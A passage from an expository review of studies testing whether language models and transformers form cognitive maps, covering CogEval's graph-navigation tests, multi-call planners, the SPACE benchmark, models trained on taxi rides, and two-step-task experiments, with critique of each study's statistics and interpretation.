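The prompts describe six graphs. The simplest is the building with six rooms, which has seven nodes including the lobby and consists of two separate lines of rooms. The second doubles the length of these lines and makes some transitions random. The third is a branching tree with seven nodes. The other three have 15, 16 and 21 nodes and a community structure, which means that the nodes form clusters with many links within them and few between them.

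The same graph can describe different things, which Momennejad and colleagues call domains. The nodes can be rooms numbered in order, rooms without such an order, or people who know each other. The paper also mentions relations between objects as a domain, but the supplement's statistical analysis includes only the two kinds of room and the people, and Momennejad names the same three in the podcast. The published results therefore show little, if anything, about objects.

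The 15 conditions fell into five groups: finding a route, reward revaluation, transition revaluation, shortcuts and detours. The experimenters also varied the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of each token. They used 0, 0.5 and 1, because a low temperature might make a plan more precise and a higher one might help the model abandon a bad first idea. With 15 conditions, six graphs, three domains and three temperatures, there are 810 possible combinations for each model.

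### What the prompts describe

The basic prompt describes two visits to the six rooms, one ending at a chest with 10 dollars in room 5 and the other at a chest with 50 dollars in room 6. The model then has to say which room to choose from the lobby to make the most money, and the correct answer is room 2.

The experimenters continued the same conversation with one of these changes:

| Test | What the model reads next | Best choice in the lobby |
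|---|---|---|
| Reward revaluation | Room 5 now has 100 dollars, and room 6 has the same amount as before | Room 1 |
| Transition revaluation | Room 3 now leads to room 6, and room 4 leads to room 5 | Room 1 |
| Shortcut | A new door in the lobby opens into room 7, which leads directly to room 6 | Room 7 |
| Detour | Room 7 leads through room 8 to room 6, and a block closes the usual door to the room with the most money | Room 7 |

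Both revaluation prompts place the visitor in rooms 3 and 4, as in the original experiment. The shortcut and detour tests also have versions with teleportation, such as a lobby with a portal to any room.

A model that repeats its first answer, room 2, fails both revaluation tests and the detour test. In the shortcut test, that answer still leads to 50 dollars, so it is wrong only if the model is also expected to take the shorter route. A model that guesses between rooms 1 and 2 passes each revaluation test half the time.

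In the podcast, Momennejad gives a social example. Ashley is friends with Matt, and Matt is friends with Michael, so a message can reach Michael through Ashley and Matt. If Matt and Michael stop talking, the sender needs a detour. If Ashley and Michael become close, there is a shortcut.

### The scores

This table gives average scores for four of the models, where 1 means every answer was correct. In the n-step task, the goal could be as far away as the graph allowed.

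| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 1 | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One-step path | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Two-step path | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Three-step path | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| n-step path | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Path to the largest reward | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Reward revaluation | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Policy revaluation | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
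| Transition revaluation | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Transition revaluation with random transitions | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| Shortcut | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| Shortcut with a portal | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Detour | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Detour with teleportation | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

GPT-4 almost always found a path of one step, but its score fell steadily as paths grew longer. It was the best model at finding paths overall, although Claude 1 did better on the ordinary shortcut test and GPT-3.5 was better at finding the largest reward. GPT-4's lowest score was on policy revaluation, which, like ordinary reward revaluation, changes a reward. The published description barely distinguishes the two tests, so it is hard to say why GPT-4 scored so much lower on policy revaluation.

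GPT-4's scores after a change are hard to interpret because it did no better before the change. It scored 0.58 when it only had to find the largest reward, compared with 0.67 after a reward changed and 0.60 after a transition changed. In the human experiments, people faced a change only after they had shown signs of learning the original arrangement. A model that gets the original question wrong hasn't shown this, so its later mistakes may have nothing to do with the change. The follow-up scores would have been more informative if they had covered only conversations in which the model answered the first question correctly.

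The experimenters also repeated the shortcut tests with a chain-of-thought prompt, which encourages a model to write out its reasoning. GPT-4's score for the new door rose from 0.56 to 1.00, while its score for the portal fell from 0.54 to 0.50. Neither chain-of-thought score varied between conversations, which suggests that these tests used a narrow set of problems. Those problems may have been easier or harder than the ones in the ordinary tests.

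### How far to trust the numbers

Momennejad and colleagues planned to collect 30 answers to each prompt at each temperature from the three OpenAI models, and one from each of the others. In the supplement, they report an average of 7.1 runs per combination, with a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 30. If all eight models had been tested as planned on the same prompts, the average would have been about 12, so the OpenAI models seem to have had fewer than 30 runs on many prompts, or to have missed some prompts altogether.

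The paper reports each score with what it calls a standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an average. Most of these numbers are far too large to be standard errors. GPT-4's n-step score, for instance, is listed with a standard error of 0.38, but on a scale from 0 to 1, an average of more than two answers can't have a standard error that high. The numbers are almost certainly standard deviations, which measure how much individual conversations differ, and a note to the podcast describes them that way.

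If the spreads reported with the scores are standard deviations, some scores are based on very few answers. Google's Bard scored 0.25 on two-step paths with a standard deviation of 0.50, exactly what one success in four conversations would produce. On the portal test with a chain-of-thought prompt, LLaMA 13B scored 0.83, higher than every other model. Its standard deviation was 0.29, which fits three conversations with scores of 1, 1 and 0.5.

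The paper also contains several smaller inconsistencies:

- The abstract mentions eight models, the main table has nine columns, and its caption says ten. The extra column is for Pythia 20B, which isn't in the list of models tested.
- The chi-squared statistic for domain, which measures how much domain helps explain the scores, is 304.06 in the text and 458.74 in the table.
- The supplement gives different statistics again for the effects of graph, model and condition.
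- The supplement names Alpaca 7B as the model with which the analysis compares the others, but also lists a separate effect for Alpaca. Claude 1 has no listed effect, so it was probably the real baseline.

The mismatches between the text and the tables appear in both the preprint that Momennejad and colleagues posted in September 2023 and the version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. They cast little doubt on the broad pattern, because every version of the analysis shows large effects of graph, model and condition and no significant effect of temperature. But the gap between GPT-4's scores of 0.67 on reward revaluation and 0.60 on transition revaluation is too small to support a conclusion about how it learns.

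### The effect of the graph

More nodes didn't always make a graph harder. Models did worse on the seven-node tree than on the two long lines of rooms, which have nearly twice as many nodes. They also did worse on the 15-node graph with three dense clusters than on the 16-node graph with four. Momennejad and colleagues point out that the 16-node graph is better connected and has more paths between its clusters.

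One of GPT-4's clearest failures was in finding the shortest path to a place one cluster away. It failed all 30 times at temperature 0 and succeeded at most 10% of the time at higher temperatures. A model gives nearly the same answer each time at temperature 0, so repeated failures there add little evidence. The results at higher temperatures are more informative, because GPT-4 could produce different routes and still rarely found the right one.

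The supplement describes another experiment on clusters. The experimenters built graphs from three groups of five nodes, with a single node in each group linked to the other groups. They began with each group as a line of five nodes and added links until every node in a group was linked to all the others. GPT-4 had to divide each graph into groups that maximised modularity, a measure of how much more often links fall inside groups than chance would predict. They compared its answer with the groups found by a standard algorithm, Leiden.

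GPT-4 did worst when the groups had few links and improved as they became denser. Extra links inside a group make it easier to recognise but also give a traveller more wrong turns, which may explain why GPT-4 did poorly on dense clusters in the route-finding tasks. Momennejad and colleagues take its uneven performance as a sign that it lacked a functional understanding of the graphs, but it could also mean only that dense groups are easier to find, for people as well as models.

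### Invented doors, loops and long routes

Momennejad and colleagues describe three kinds of mistake in the graphs with dense clusters. Sometimes a model used a connection that didn't exist, such as a door between rooms 12 and 16. More than 20% of GPT-4's four-step plans contained a nonexistent connection. Models also went in loops, although their instructions were to find the shortest path. Sometimes they took a needlessly long route, even to a room next door.

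GPT-4 scored 0.99 on one-step paths, so it can't have made the last mistake often when the goal was one step away. Other models had more basic problems, and some repeated the question or produced gibberish.

In the podcast, Momennejad distinguishes a route that reaches the goal by a longer path from one that can't reach it at all. The distinction is useful because a subject that takes a long but valid route knows at least some of the connections. A rat that reached the food by the longer path in Tolman and Honzik's detour maze would still have shown that it knew a way there. CogEval's overall scores don't show how many of the wrong answers were long but valid routes.

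### Telling the model how to search

If a model fails because it doesn't search properly, telling it how to search might help. The experimenters added a short description of either breadth-first or depth-first search to some of GPT-4's prompts. Breadth-first search checks every place one step from the start, then every place two steps away, and so on, so it always finds a shortest path if any path exists. Depth-first search follows one branch as far as it can before going back to try another, so the first path it finds may not be the shortest.

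The effect depended on the task and the temperature. Both descriptions helped GPT-4 count the clusters in a graph at temperatures 0 and 0.5, but helped less at 1. Both also helped it find the shortest path within a cluster, and breadth-first search was most effective at temperature 0. When the goal was one cluster away, breadth-first search helped slightly at temperature 0.5, and there was no improvement in the other conditions.

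The preprint presented these results as an improvement on several tasks. The published paper moved them to the supplement and emphasised that GPT-4 still struggled with paths of several steps. The supplement describes the effects as inconsistent and non-monotonic, and does not explain them.

These results don't rule out a problem with search. GPT-4 received a general description of each method but no worked example, and it could only keep a list of visited places in its own answer. A person can understand a description of breadth-first search and still lose track halfway through a graph of 15 rooms.

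### The argument that the models lacked a map

Momennejad and colleagues' argument has five steps:

1. To plan a route that no one has described, a subject must join separate connections together.
2. The models could list the connections in a prompt correctly.
3. They often failed to join these connections into a valid route in the more complex graphs.
4. They did better in simple graphs, but there the prompt already contained whole routes that they could retrieve.
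5. The models therefore didn't understand cognitive maps, which explains why they couldn't plan consistently.

The CogEval paper states its conclusion more cautiously in some places than in others. One heading reads "No evidence for understanding cognitive maps or planning", while the discussion says that the results fit the hypothesis that the models lack such understanding. The published version is also milder than the preprint. The preprint's summary said that language models do not have emergent planning capacities (an ability to plan that appears without specific training), while the published summary says only that the eight models performed poorly.

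The CogEval paper claims that the models could list the connections, but it doesn't report how often the lists were correct. A complete list of connections is a graph, so a model that can produce one has the information it needs to plan. But the prompt already stated each connection, so a model could produce the list by copying, without having formed a map.

### A failure of search

The argument is weakest where it infers from poor planning that a language model lacks a cognitive map. A model-based learner can store every connection correctly and still fail because it searches poorly, as one of Wan and colleagues' grid-world agents did.

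GPT-4's scores on different path lengths fit this explanation. It got 99% of one-step paths right. If its only problem had been an occasional mistake about a connection, it should have found about 97% of three-step paths (0.99³ ≈ 0.97), but it found 55%. This comparison is rough because the tests may have used different mixtures of graphs, but it suggests that GPT-4 had trouble choosing which connections to follow. That choice quickly gets harder as paths get longer. In a cluster of five rooms that all connect to each other, a traveller has four choices at each step, so there are 64 possible three-step walks from any room.

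Loops and long routes also look like mistakes in search, because every door in them can be real. Invented doors look more like signs of a faulty map, though a model that writes a plan one token at a time might also invent a door because it has reached a dead end and still has to finish the route.

Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023) found in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* that GPT-4 could do much better without any change to its weights. They mention that language models could often recognise an invalid path when asked about it separately, even though the models had proposed such paths themselves. So they divided planning between several calls to GPT-4. One call proposed the next move, another checked whether it was valid, and a third decided whether the plan had reached the goal.

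They tested this system on the 15-room graph, using 20 pairs of rooms for each path length. The table shows the percentage of problems solved:

| Method | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 with instructions only | 75 | 40 | 20 |
| GPT-4 with solved examples | 74 | 74 | 42 |
| GPT-4 with examples that showed the reasoning | 95 | 79 | 47 |
| Separate calls to propose and check moves | 100 | 100 | 95 |

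Some of the improvement came from the examples, which the system with separate calls also received. But with examples alone, GPT-4 scored below 50% on four-step paths, and adding the separate calls raised this to 95%. The separate calls also eliminated invented doors on this task. When GPT-4 had only instructions, 18% of its moves on four-step problems were invalid.

This is good evidence that many of GPT-4's failures came from poor control and checking of its search. The weights already contained the abilities the system needed, and the prompt contained the connections. But it isn't evidence that GPT-4 had a cognitive map all along. Each call could look up the doors in the prompt, and ordinary code carried the result to the next call. A system can find a route this way without ever representing the whole building.

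The same method helped less when the rewards changed. Mondal and colleagues tested reward revaluation on 13 starting points. GPT-4 solved 31% with instructions only and 54% with examples, while the system with separate calls averaged 48%. Checking each door doesn't help if the system is heading for the wrong reward, but 13 problems are too few to say much about why it failed.

CogEval also predates models trained to write long reasoning before they answer, which gives them more room to search. Newer models still depend on written reasoning. In the grid mazes of *SpatialBench*, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed completely without it but reached 78% with it.

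### Success by retrieval

Success in the small graphs doesn't prove that a model has a map, as Momennejad and colleagues recognise. The six-room prompt describes the whole journey from the lobby to each chest. To find the larger reward, a model only has to compare 10 dollars with 50 and name the first room in the journey that leads to the 50. After the reward changes, it can replace 10 with 100 and make the same comparison.

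Transition revaluation requires a little more, because the model must join the start of one journey to the end of the other. This is a real inference, but it combines only two facts, like the one Seward's rats made. The model has just read both facts and has only two answers to choose from.

The prompts describe complete journeys through the simple graphs, but for the larger graphs with clusters they list only which places connect directly. The larger graphs require more search and their prompts also give less help, so we can't tell how much of the drop in scores is due to the graphs' structure.

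An experimenter could separate these effects by describing the six rooms as a shuffled list of doors. If GPT-4 then did much worse, its earlier success probably depended on retrieving the journeys. The experimenter could also describe the clusters as walks that together use every door but never include the route in the question. If GPT-4 did well with these walks and badly with the list, the format of the prompt would matter more than the graph.

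## Shortcut and detour tests of language models since CogEval

CogEval's low scores on shortcuts and detours came from 2023 models. As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published scores on the same prompts for reasoning models from 2025 and 2026, so we don't know whether current models would pass. The newer evidence comes from other designs, including a planner built from several calls to GPT-4, a benchmark that walks a model through a building, and small models trained on taxi rides.

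### A locked door in the 15-room graph

Mondal and colleagues came closest to rerunning CogEval's tests when they tested their planner on one of its hardest graphs. GPT-4 first had to find the shortest path to the larger of two rewards without passing through the room with the smaller one. It then had to plan again after being told that one door was locked and another had opened. For example, the door from room 1 to room 11 was locked, and room 13 now led to room 11. The test had 13 problems, each with a different starting room.

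For this task, the planner also searched two moves ahead, with two options at each move, and used another call to GPT-4 to estimate how many steps would remain after that.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved. The last two rows are averages over several plans for each problem.

| Method | Original doors | After the change |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 with instructions only | 54 | 54 |
| GPT-4 with solved examples | 91 | 38 |
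| GPT-4 with examples that showed the reasoning | 91 | 69 |
| Several copies of GPT-4 debating the answer | 73 | 38 |
| Tree-of-thought, an earlier search method | 55 | 33 |
| Planner with separate roles | 100 | 85 |

The planner did best, but its lead of 85% to 54% is only about four problems out of 13. Solved examples helped GPT-4 a lot with the original doors but seemed to hurt it after the change. All the examples came from the old arrangement, so GPT-4 may have copied routes that used the locked door, much as a rat with a strong habit keeps running its old route. But the drop from 54% to 38% is two problems, which could easily be chance.

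Even when its examples came from a different building, a seven-room tree, the planner solved 80% of the ordinary reward problems in the 15-room graph, compared with 65% for GPT-4 with examples that showed the reasoning. To find out which parts of the planner mattered, Mondal and colleagues removed them one at a time and tested it on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The full planner solved 74% of the three-disk problems. It solved 27% without the call that checked moves and 32% without looking ahead.

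Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *How Language Models Extrapolate Outside the Training Data*, had a single model do the search instead. They trained it on 50,000 grids described in text, none larger than 10 × 10, and tested it on grids of up to 20 × 20. Models that learned to give only the route, or to trace the route backwards first, failed on the larger grids. Models that learned to write out the whole search, including moves that led nowhere, solved many of them. Kim and colleagues call this written search a cognitive map, although the prompt already described the whole grid and the training added a way to search it. Each grid had exactly one valid path, so no shortcuts were available.

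### SPACE: a walkthrough with a shortcut

In *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2024) replaced the list of doors with a walkthrough. Their benchmark, SPACE, contains 30 virtual environments with ten layouts, and paintings on the walls serve as landmarks. In the shortcut test, the model watches a walk from the start to the goal that takes unnecessary detours. It then returns to the start and chooses one move at a time, with a new view after each. The designers made sure that there was a shorter route that the walkthrough had not used. Unlike Tolman's rats, the model is told that the walkthrough may contain detours and is asked to find a faster route.

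The test comes in three forms. In the first, the model sees images from a camera at the walker's position. In the second, it sees an overhead picture of the small area around the walker. The third converts this picture to text, as a 5 × 5 array of characters with 0 for an obstacle, 1 for open floor, letters for landmarks and an asterisk for the walker. The model isn't told which places connect, so it has to work out how successive views fit together.

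Ramakrishnan and colleagues score each run by whether the model reaches the goal and how far it walks:

score = S × L / max(P, L)

S is 1 if the model reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't, L is the length of the shortest route, and P is the distance the model walked. If the shortcut is 10 metres long, a model that takes it scores 1, and a model that arrives after 20 metres scores 0.5.

This table gives average scores in per cent for two of the models. In the first task, the walkthrough showed the shortest route and the model only had to repeat it. In the last task, the model had to choose the correct sketch map from four, so guessing would score 25% on average.

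| Model and form of the test | Repeat the route | Find a shortcut | Choose the map |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o, first-person images | 6.6 | 6.4 | 33.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first-person images | 7.4 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o, overhead images | 23.6 | 25.9 | 33.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, overhead images | 15.4 | 13.7 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o, text | 27.5 | 26.6 | 46.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, text | 26.5 | 20.0 | 51.7 |

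GPT-4o had the highest shortcut score of any model, 26.6%. This could mean that it took the shortcut perfectly in about a quarter of its runs, or that it reached the goal by a route twice as long as the shortcut in about half of them. A model that copied the walkthrough, including its detours, would also score above zero.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that the models fall short of the spatial intelligence of animals, but they did not test any animals. Twenty-nine people answered the multiple-choice questions. They chose the correct map 96.6% of the time after first-person images, 100% after overhead images and 66.7% after text. They didn't take the shortcut test because it would have required meeting the experimenters in person, so there is no human score to compare with GPT-4o's 26.6%.

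The models' failure is also weak evidence about shortcuts in particular, because they were about as bad at repeating a route they had just watched. Rats in the sunburst maze, by contrast, had shown they could run the trained route before Tolman's team removed it. A model that can't repeat a route it has seen may lack a cognitive map, but it may also have trouble remembering the walkthrough or carrying out a plan.

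Ramakrishnan and colleagues checked whether the models could interpret their inputs. GPT-4o always identified its own position in the text array, and it averaged 90.9% on six questions about the array's contents, so misreading a single array is unlikely to explain most of its failures in the text form. When it saw two consecutive first-person images, however, it correctly named the move between them only 59.3% of the time. The walkthroughs had between 61 and 240 images, so a model that tracked its position this way would soon have the wrong location.

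Another task in SPACE showed the model the whole maze at every step, so it did not have to remember anything. In the text version, GPT-4o reached the goal in 21.5% of these mazes and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 10.0%. Both models evidently had trouble finding or following a route even when shown the whole maze.

### What newer models have done

No later scores on SPACE's shortcut test seem to exist either. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) ranks GPT-5 first overall on eight spatial benchmarks, but an average over questions about sizes and positions doesn't measure whether a model can find a new route. Several other studies are closer to the maze experiments.

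In *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026), models moved through text grids while seeing only the 5 × 5 cells around them. Only models trained to reason navigated well, especially after five solved examples. In the hardest grid, many models headed straight up the central columns, which looked like the shortest route from their position. Finding the shorter route required exploring elsewhere.

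*LLM-BabyBench* (2025) measures how much walls lengthen a route. It calls the extra moves a detour, although nothing changes after the model has learned the way. Models completed far fewer tasks when the detour was long, but these tasks also need longer plans, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. Some of the strong models' successes on large grids did require going around walls, so these models could do more than walk straight towards the goal.

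*Assessing Consciousness-Related Behaviors in Large Language Models Using the Maze Test* (2025) found that early reasoning models also had trouble with long routes. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 80.1% when partly correct paths earned credit, but got the whole path right in only 14.7% of cases. It seems to have handled individual moves but made a mistake somewhere along most paths.

*CheeseBench* (2026) is closer to Tolman's work because it turns standard rodent experiments into tasks for language models. The best open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, succeeded 68.0% of the time, compared with 38.0% for an agent that moved at random and roughly 70 to 90% for rodents. Larger models from the same family did worse. These scores are somewhat inflated because they use the best of three ways of displaying each task. No open model scored above 10% in a maze where the subject has to remember which of several arms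 it has visited, compared with about 70% for rodents.

Together these studies suggest that training models to reason improves their navigation. The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o are therefore a poor guide to how today's models would do on shortcut and detour tests, which no one has yet run on them.

### Taxi rides through Manhattan

The models in CogEval and SPACE had to learn a new place from a prompt. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead trained transformers from scratch on taxi rides, so the models had to store all their knowledge of the streets in their weights. The map of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each ride consists of an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions, such as north or south-west, and the models learned to predict the next direction.

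Vafa and colleagues made three sets of rides and trained a model on each. The first set followed the shortest routes between real pickup and drop-off points, the second followed routes between such points that were shortest after small random changes to the street lengths, and the third wandered at random across the same map. All three models gave valid routes 96% to 99% of the time for pairs of origins and destinations that were not in their training data. The model trained on the shortest routes found the true shortest route in 97% of cases.

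The experimenters then forced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's chosen direction with another legal one, either picked at random or the one to which the model assigned the lowest probability. A route to the destination always remained. The table shows the percentage of rides that were still valid.

| Training rides | Forced direction | No detours | 1% of steps | 10% | 50% | 75% |
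|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shortest routes | Random | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest routes | Least likely | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | Random | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |
| Random walks | Least likely | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

At a detour rate of 1%, the first model failed on 31% to 34% of rides. The sizes of its training data imply an average ride of about 38 moves, and about 32% of rides of that length would contain at least one forced direction (1 − 0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.32). This rough estimate suggests that a single forced direction was usually enough to make the model fail.

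The model trained on random walks did far better, probably because its training rides often approached a destination from unusual directions. This resembles the difference between a rat that has explored a maze and one that has only run the rewarded route. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. A model trained on synthetic games played almost perfectly after forced moves, while a model trained on championship games failed immediately.

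The experimenters also tried to draw the map that each model's routes implied, keeping the true intersections and adding a new street only when a route could not fit the existing ones. Even for the model trained on random walks, the resulting map contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have had to pass over others. A few mistakes in writing down directions could not easily explain this, because when the experimenters added random mistakes to perfect routes at the same rate as the model's, the map came out much closer to the real one.

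Another test compared two taxis that had reached the same intersection by different routes and had the same destination. Any continuation that is legal for one is therefore legal for the other. The model trained on random walks treated the two routes consistently only about half the time, and the other two models did so at most 10% of the time. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models' maps were incoherent and that this made them fail when they had to take a detour.

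### A good map and a lost driver

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the model trained on random walks and concluded instead that it had a good map but sometimes lost track of the taxi's position. They could identify the taxi's current intersection from the model's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also found that the model stored most of the connections between intersections and used its record of the current position to choose legal moves.

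Errors in tracking the current location could produce the strange streets in the reconstructed map. If the model confuses one intersection with another, its next directions may be valid from the wrong intersection but impossible from the actual one. Vafa and colleagues' comparison with random mistakes doesn't rule this out, because each random mistake affected a single direction and left the rest of the route correct.

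Beckmann and colleagues found that a single forced move in the detour test disturbed the model no more than an ordinary one. But the forced moves are in the model's least favoured direction, which nearly always leads away from the destination. Repeated forcing therefore leaves the taxi far from its destination after a very long ride, a situation the model had almost never been in during training. Separating the effect of a detour from the effect of a long ride would require comparing forced and unforced rides of the same length and at the same distance from the destination.

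The comparison of two routes to the same intersection has a similar weakness, because the score depends heavily on how difficult the rest of the ride is. When Beckmann and colleagues moved the destination farther away and left the two routes unchanged, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, even though they could still read the correct intersection from the model in 99.8% of cases.

As a further check, they kept strengthening the model's internal signal for its true position while it drove. In their version of the detour test, where 75% of moves were forced at first, this raised the success rate from 63.1% to 71.9%. The result supports their explanation, but the correction removed only about a quarter of the failures. It also supplied information that a real navigator would have to work out.

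Their defence doesn't extend to the other two models. With the same method, only 12.7% of intersections reached 90% accuracy in the model trained on shortest routes, and 17.1% in the one trained on slightly altered shortest routes. Both models almost always failed the detour test. The original verdict seems right for them, at least in that neither had anything like a usable map of the whole city.

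Model design also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used random walks to train models that were much smaller than Vafa and colleagues' largest one but had as many layers. According to Beckmann and colleagues, a model of this size and depth reached the destination in 77.5% of detour tests with ordinary training. Training it to also predict its own next internal state raised this only to 78.5%. The small models' maps were about as good as the large model's, but the small models lost track of their location less often.

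### How new the routes were

As with the animals, a route has to be new to count, and the three designs meet this condition in different ways.

| Design | How the model learns the place | What is new in the test | What a failure could also mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogEval's graphs | Reads a description | A changed connection, stated in words | Poor search |
| SPACE | Watches one walkthrough | A route the walkthrough did not take | Poor memory, or trouble following any route |
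| Taxi rides | Trains on millions of rides | A pair of endpoints, then forced positions | Losing track of position |

In CogEval and Mondal and colleagues' version of it, the route is new, but the model reads about every part of it. A rat in Tolman and Honzik's detour maze met a block and had to work out another route. When the experimenter tells the model that a door is locked and that room 13 now leads to room 11, the model learns about the new connection as well as the block. It has to combine that connection with the others, so the task is partly a test of transition revaluation.

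The shortcut in SPACE is a new route, but the model may have seen parts of it during the walkthrough, because the text view extends two cells in every direction and would show a passage beside the original path. The model can also look around during the test and correct its course. This is fair, since animals can do the same, but a success might come more from careful exploration than from a map formed beforehand. An experimenter could check by scoring the first turn that separates the shortcut from the old route. *Thinking on Maps* (2025) asks agents that have explored a city grid to pick the shortest of several listed routes, which spares them from having to carry out a plan, though an agent that can recognise a short route may still be unable to think of one.

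The taxi rides are the closest to learning by experience, though the model gets only directions and no view of the streets. Vafa and colleagues kept every test pair of origin and destination out of the training data, but that data could still include a test route as the last part of a longer ride.

Forced detours have the same problem. There are about 21 million combinations of a current intersection and a destination, and the random walks contain 4.7 billion tokens, an average of more than 200 per combination. Coverage is uneven because most of the tokens are close to a destination, but a model could still often recover from a forced turn by repeating directions it had learned for that intersection and destination. It would need a very large collection of such responses, but it would not need to know how the streets connect. Detour scores, whether high or low, therefore don't prove whether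 a model has a map, and the case that this model has one rests on what Beckmann and colleagues found inside it.

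## Which kind of learner does a language model resemble?

The six-room test separates model-free, successor and model-based learners with a one-time change. Psychologists also use the two-step task, in which the rewards change a little on every trial. Daw, Gershman and colleagues gave this task to people in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), and other researchers have since given it to language models.

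### Common and rare trips

In a popular version of the task, the subject travels to planets to collect treasure. A red ship flies to planet X on 70% of trips (a common transition) and to planet Y on the other 30% (a rare transition). A blue ship does the reverse. On each planet, the subject chooses between two aliens. Each alien's chance of giving treasure drifts slowly between 25% and 75%, so the subject has to keep learning.

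For simplicity, suppose each planet has only one alien and the subject initially values both aliens and both ships at 0.5. The subject takes the red ship, which rarely goes to planet Y, but lands there this time and gets treasure. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of the alien on Y rises to 0.75.

A model-based learner now works out what each ship is worth:

Red: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

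Blue: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

After a learner takes the red ship to Y and finds treasure there, its next choice depends on how it learns. A model-based learner takes the blue ship, because that ship is more likely to reach Y. A model-free learner learns only that the red ship led to treasure, so it raises the red ship's value to 0.75, leaves the blue ship's at 0.5, and takes the red ship again.

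The table gives the values of the red and blue ships after each kind of trip on the red ship.

| Trip and result | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common, treasure | 0.75 and 0.5 (stays) | 0.675 and 0.575 (stays) |
| Common, no treasure | 0.25 and 0.5 (switches) | 0.325 and 0.425 (switches) |
| Rare, treasure | 0.75 and 0.5 (stays) | 0.575 and 0.675 (switches) |
| Rare, no treasure | 0.25 and 0.5 (switches) | 0.425 and 0.325 (stays) |

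The two learners disagree only after rare trips, so those trips tell an experimenter which one a subject resembles.

Daw and colleagues tested 17 adults on 201 trials each, using Tibetan characters and coloured boxes in place of ships and planets. Participants knew that each first choice led mainly to one second-stage pair, but they had to learn which. They tended to repeat rewarded choices, as a model-free learner would, but this tendency also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two learners to each person's choices, the median weight on the model-based learner was 39%.

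The task can't easily distinguish a model-based learner from one that uses a successor representation. Only the rewards drift, so a successor learner whose table had settled at 70% and 30% would calculate the same values for the ships as the model-based learner. Brain scans in the same study showed that activity in the ventral striatum, which researchers usually associate with model-free learning, also reflected model-based predictions. Russek and colleagues cite findings like this as one reason to propose that the brain learns a successor representation. In the results below, "model-based" therefore means little more than "not purely model-free".

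### GPT-3 and the models that followed

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave the spaceship version to the largest GPT-3 model. They ran 200 simulations of 20 imaginary days each. On each day, the prompt listed every earlier trip and its result, and GPT-3 chose a ship and then an alien.

GPT-3 was less likely to stay with its ship after a rare trip that brought treasure, and more likely to stay after a rare trip that didn't. The two statistical tests together cover all 3,800 pairs of consecutive days, so the tests seem to compare rare trips with common ones. Both differences point towards model-based choice, though the effect was much weaker after trips without treasure. Binz and Schulz concluded that GPT-3 used a deliberate model-based approach. They also warned that its behaviour might depend on the wording of the prompt, and that standard psychological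 tasks might be too easy.

*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) repeated the task with 35 models as part of a set of seven psychology experiments. It measured "model-basedness" as how much a reward's effect on the next choice depended on whether the trip had been common or rare. On a scale where 0 is random choice and 1 is the average person, GPT-4 scored well above 1. Larger models tended to score higher, but the sizes of some commercial models were estimates. More training data and extra training on code made no clear difference.

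A score above 1 makes GPT-4 less like people, who mix the two strategies. It doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4 collected more treasure, because both strategies earn the same on average in this task, according to *CogBench*.

The wording of the prompt makes these results hard to interpret. *CogBench* names each spaceship after the planet it usually reaches. In one possible trial, the traveller boards the spaceship to planet Y, arrives at planet X and receives treasure. The model then has to choose between the spaceship to planet X and the spaceship to planet Y. A program could make the model-based choice in all four rows of the table without tracking where the ships go. It would only have to name the last planet visited if that planet gave treasure, and the other planet if it didn't.

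People in the original experiment had to learn which character led to which colour, whereas the model can read this from the names in the prompt. An experimenter could test whether this matters by calling the ships red and blue, or by giving them random letters.

The score also changed a great deal with the instructions. In *CogBench*, asking GPT-4, PaLM 2, LLaMA 2 and two versions of Claude to reason step by step raised model-basedness by about 65% on average. Asking them to identify the key concepts and then reason from them raised it by about 119%. The weights were the same, so the score reflects how a model responds to a particular prompt more than a fixed way of learning.

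### Signals inside Llama

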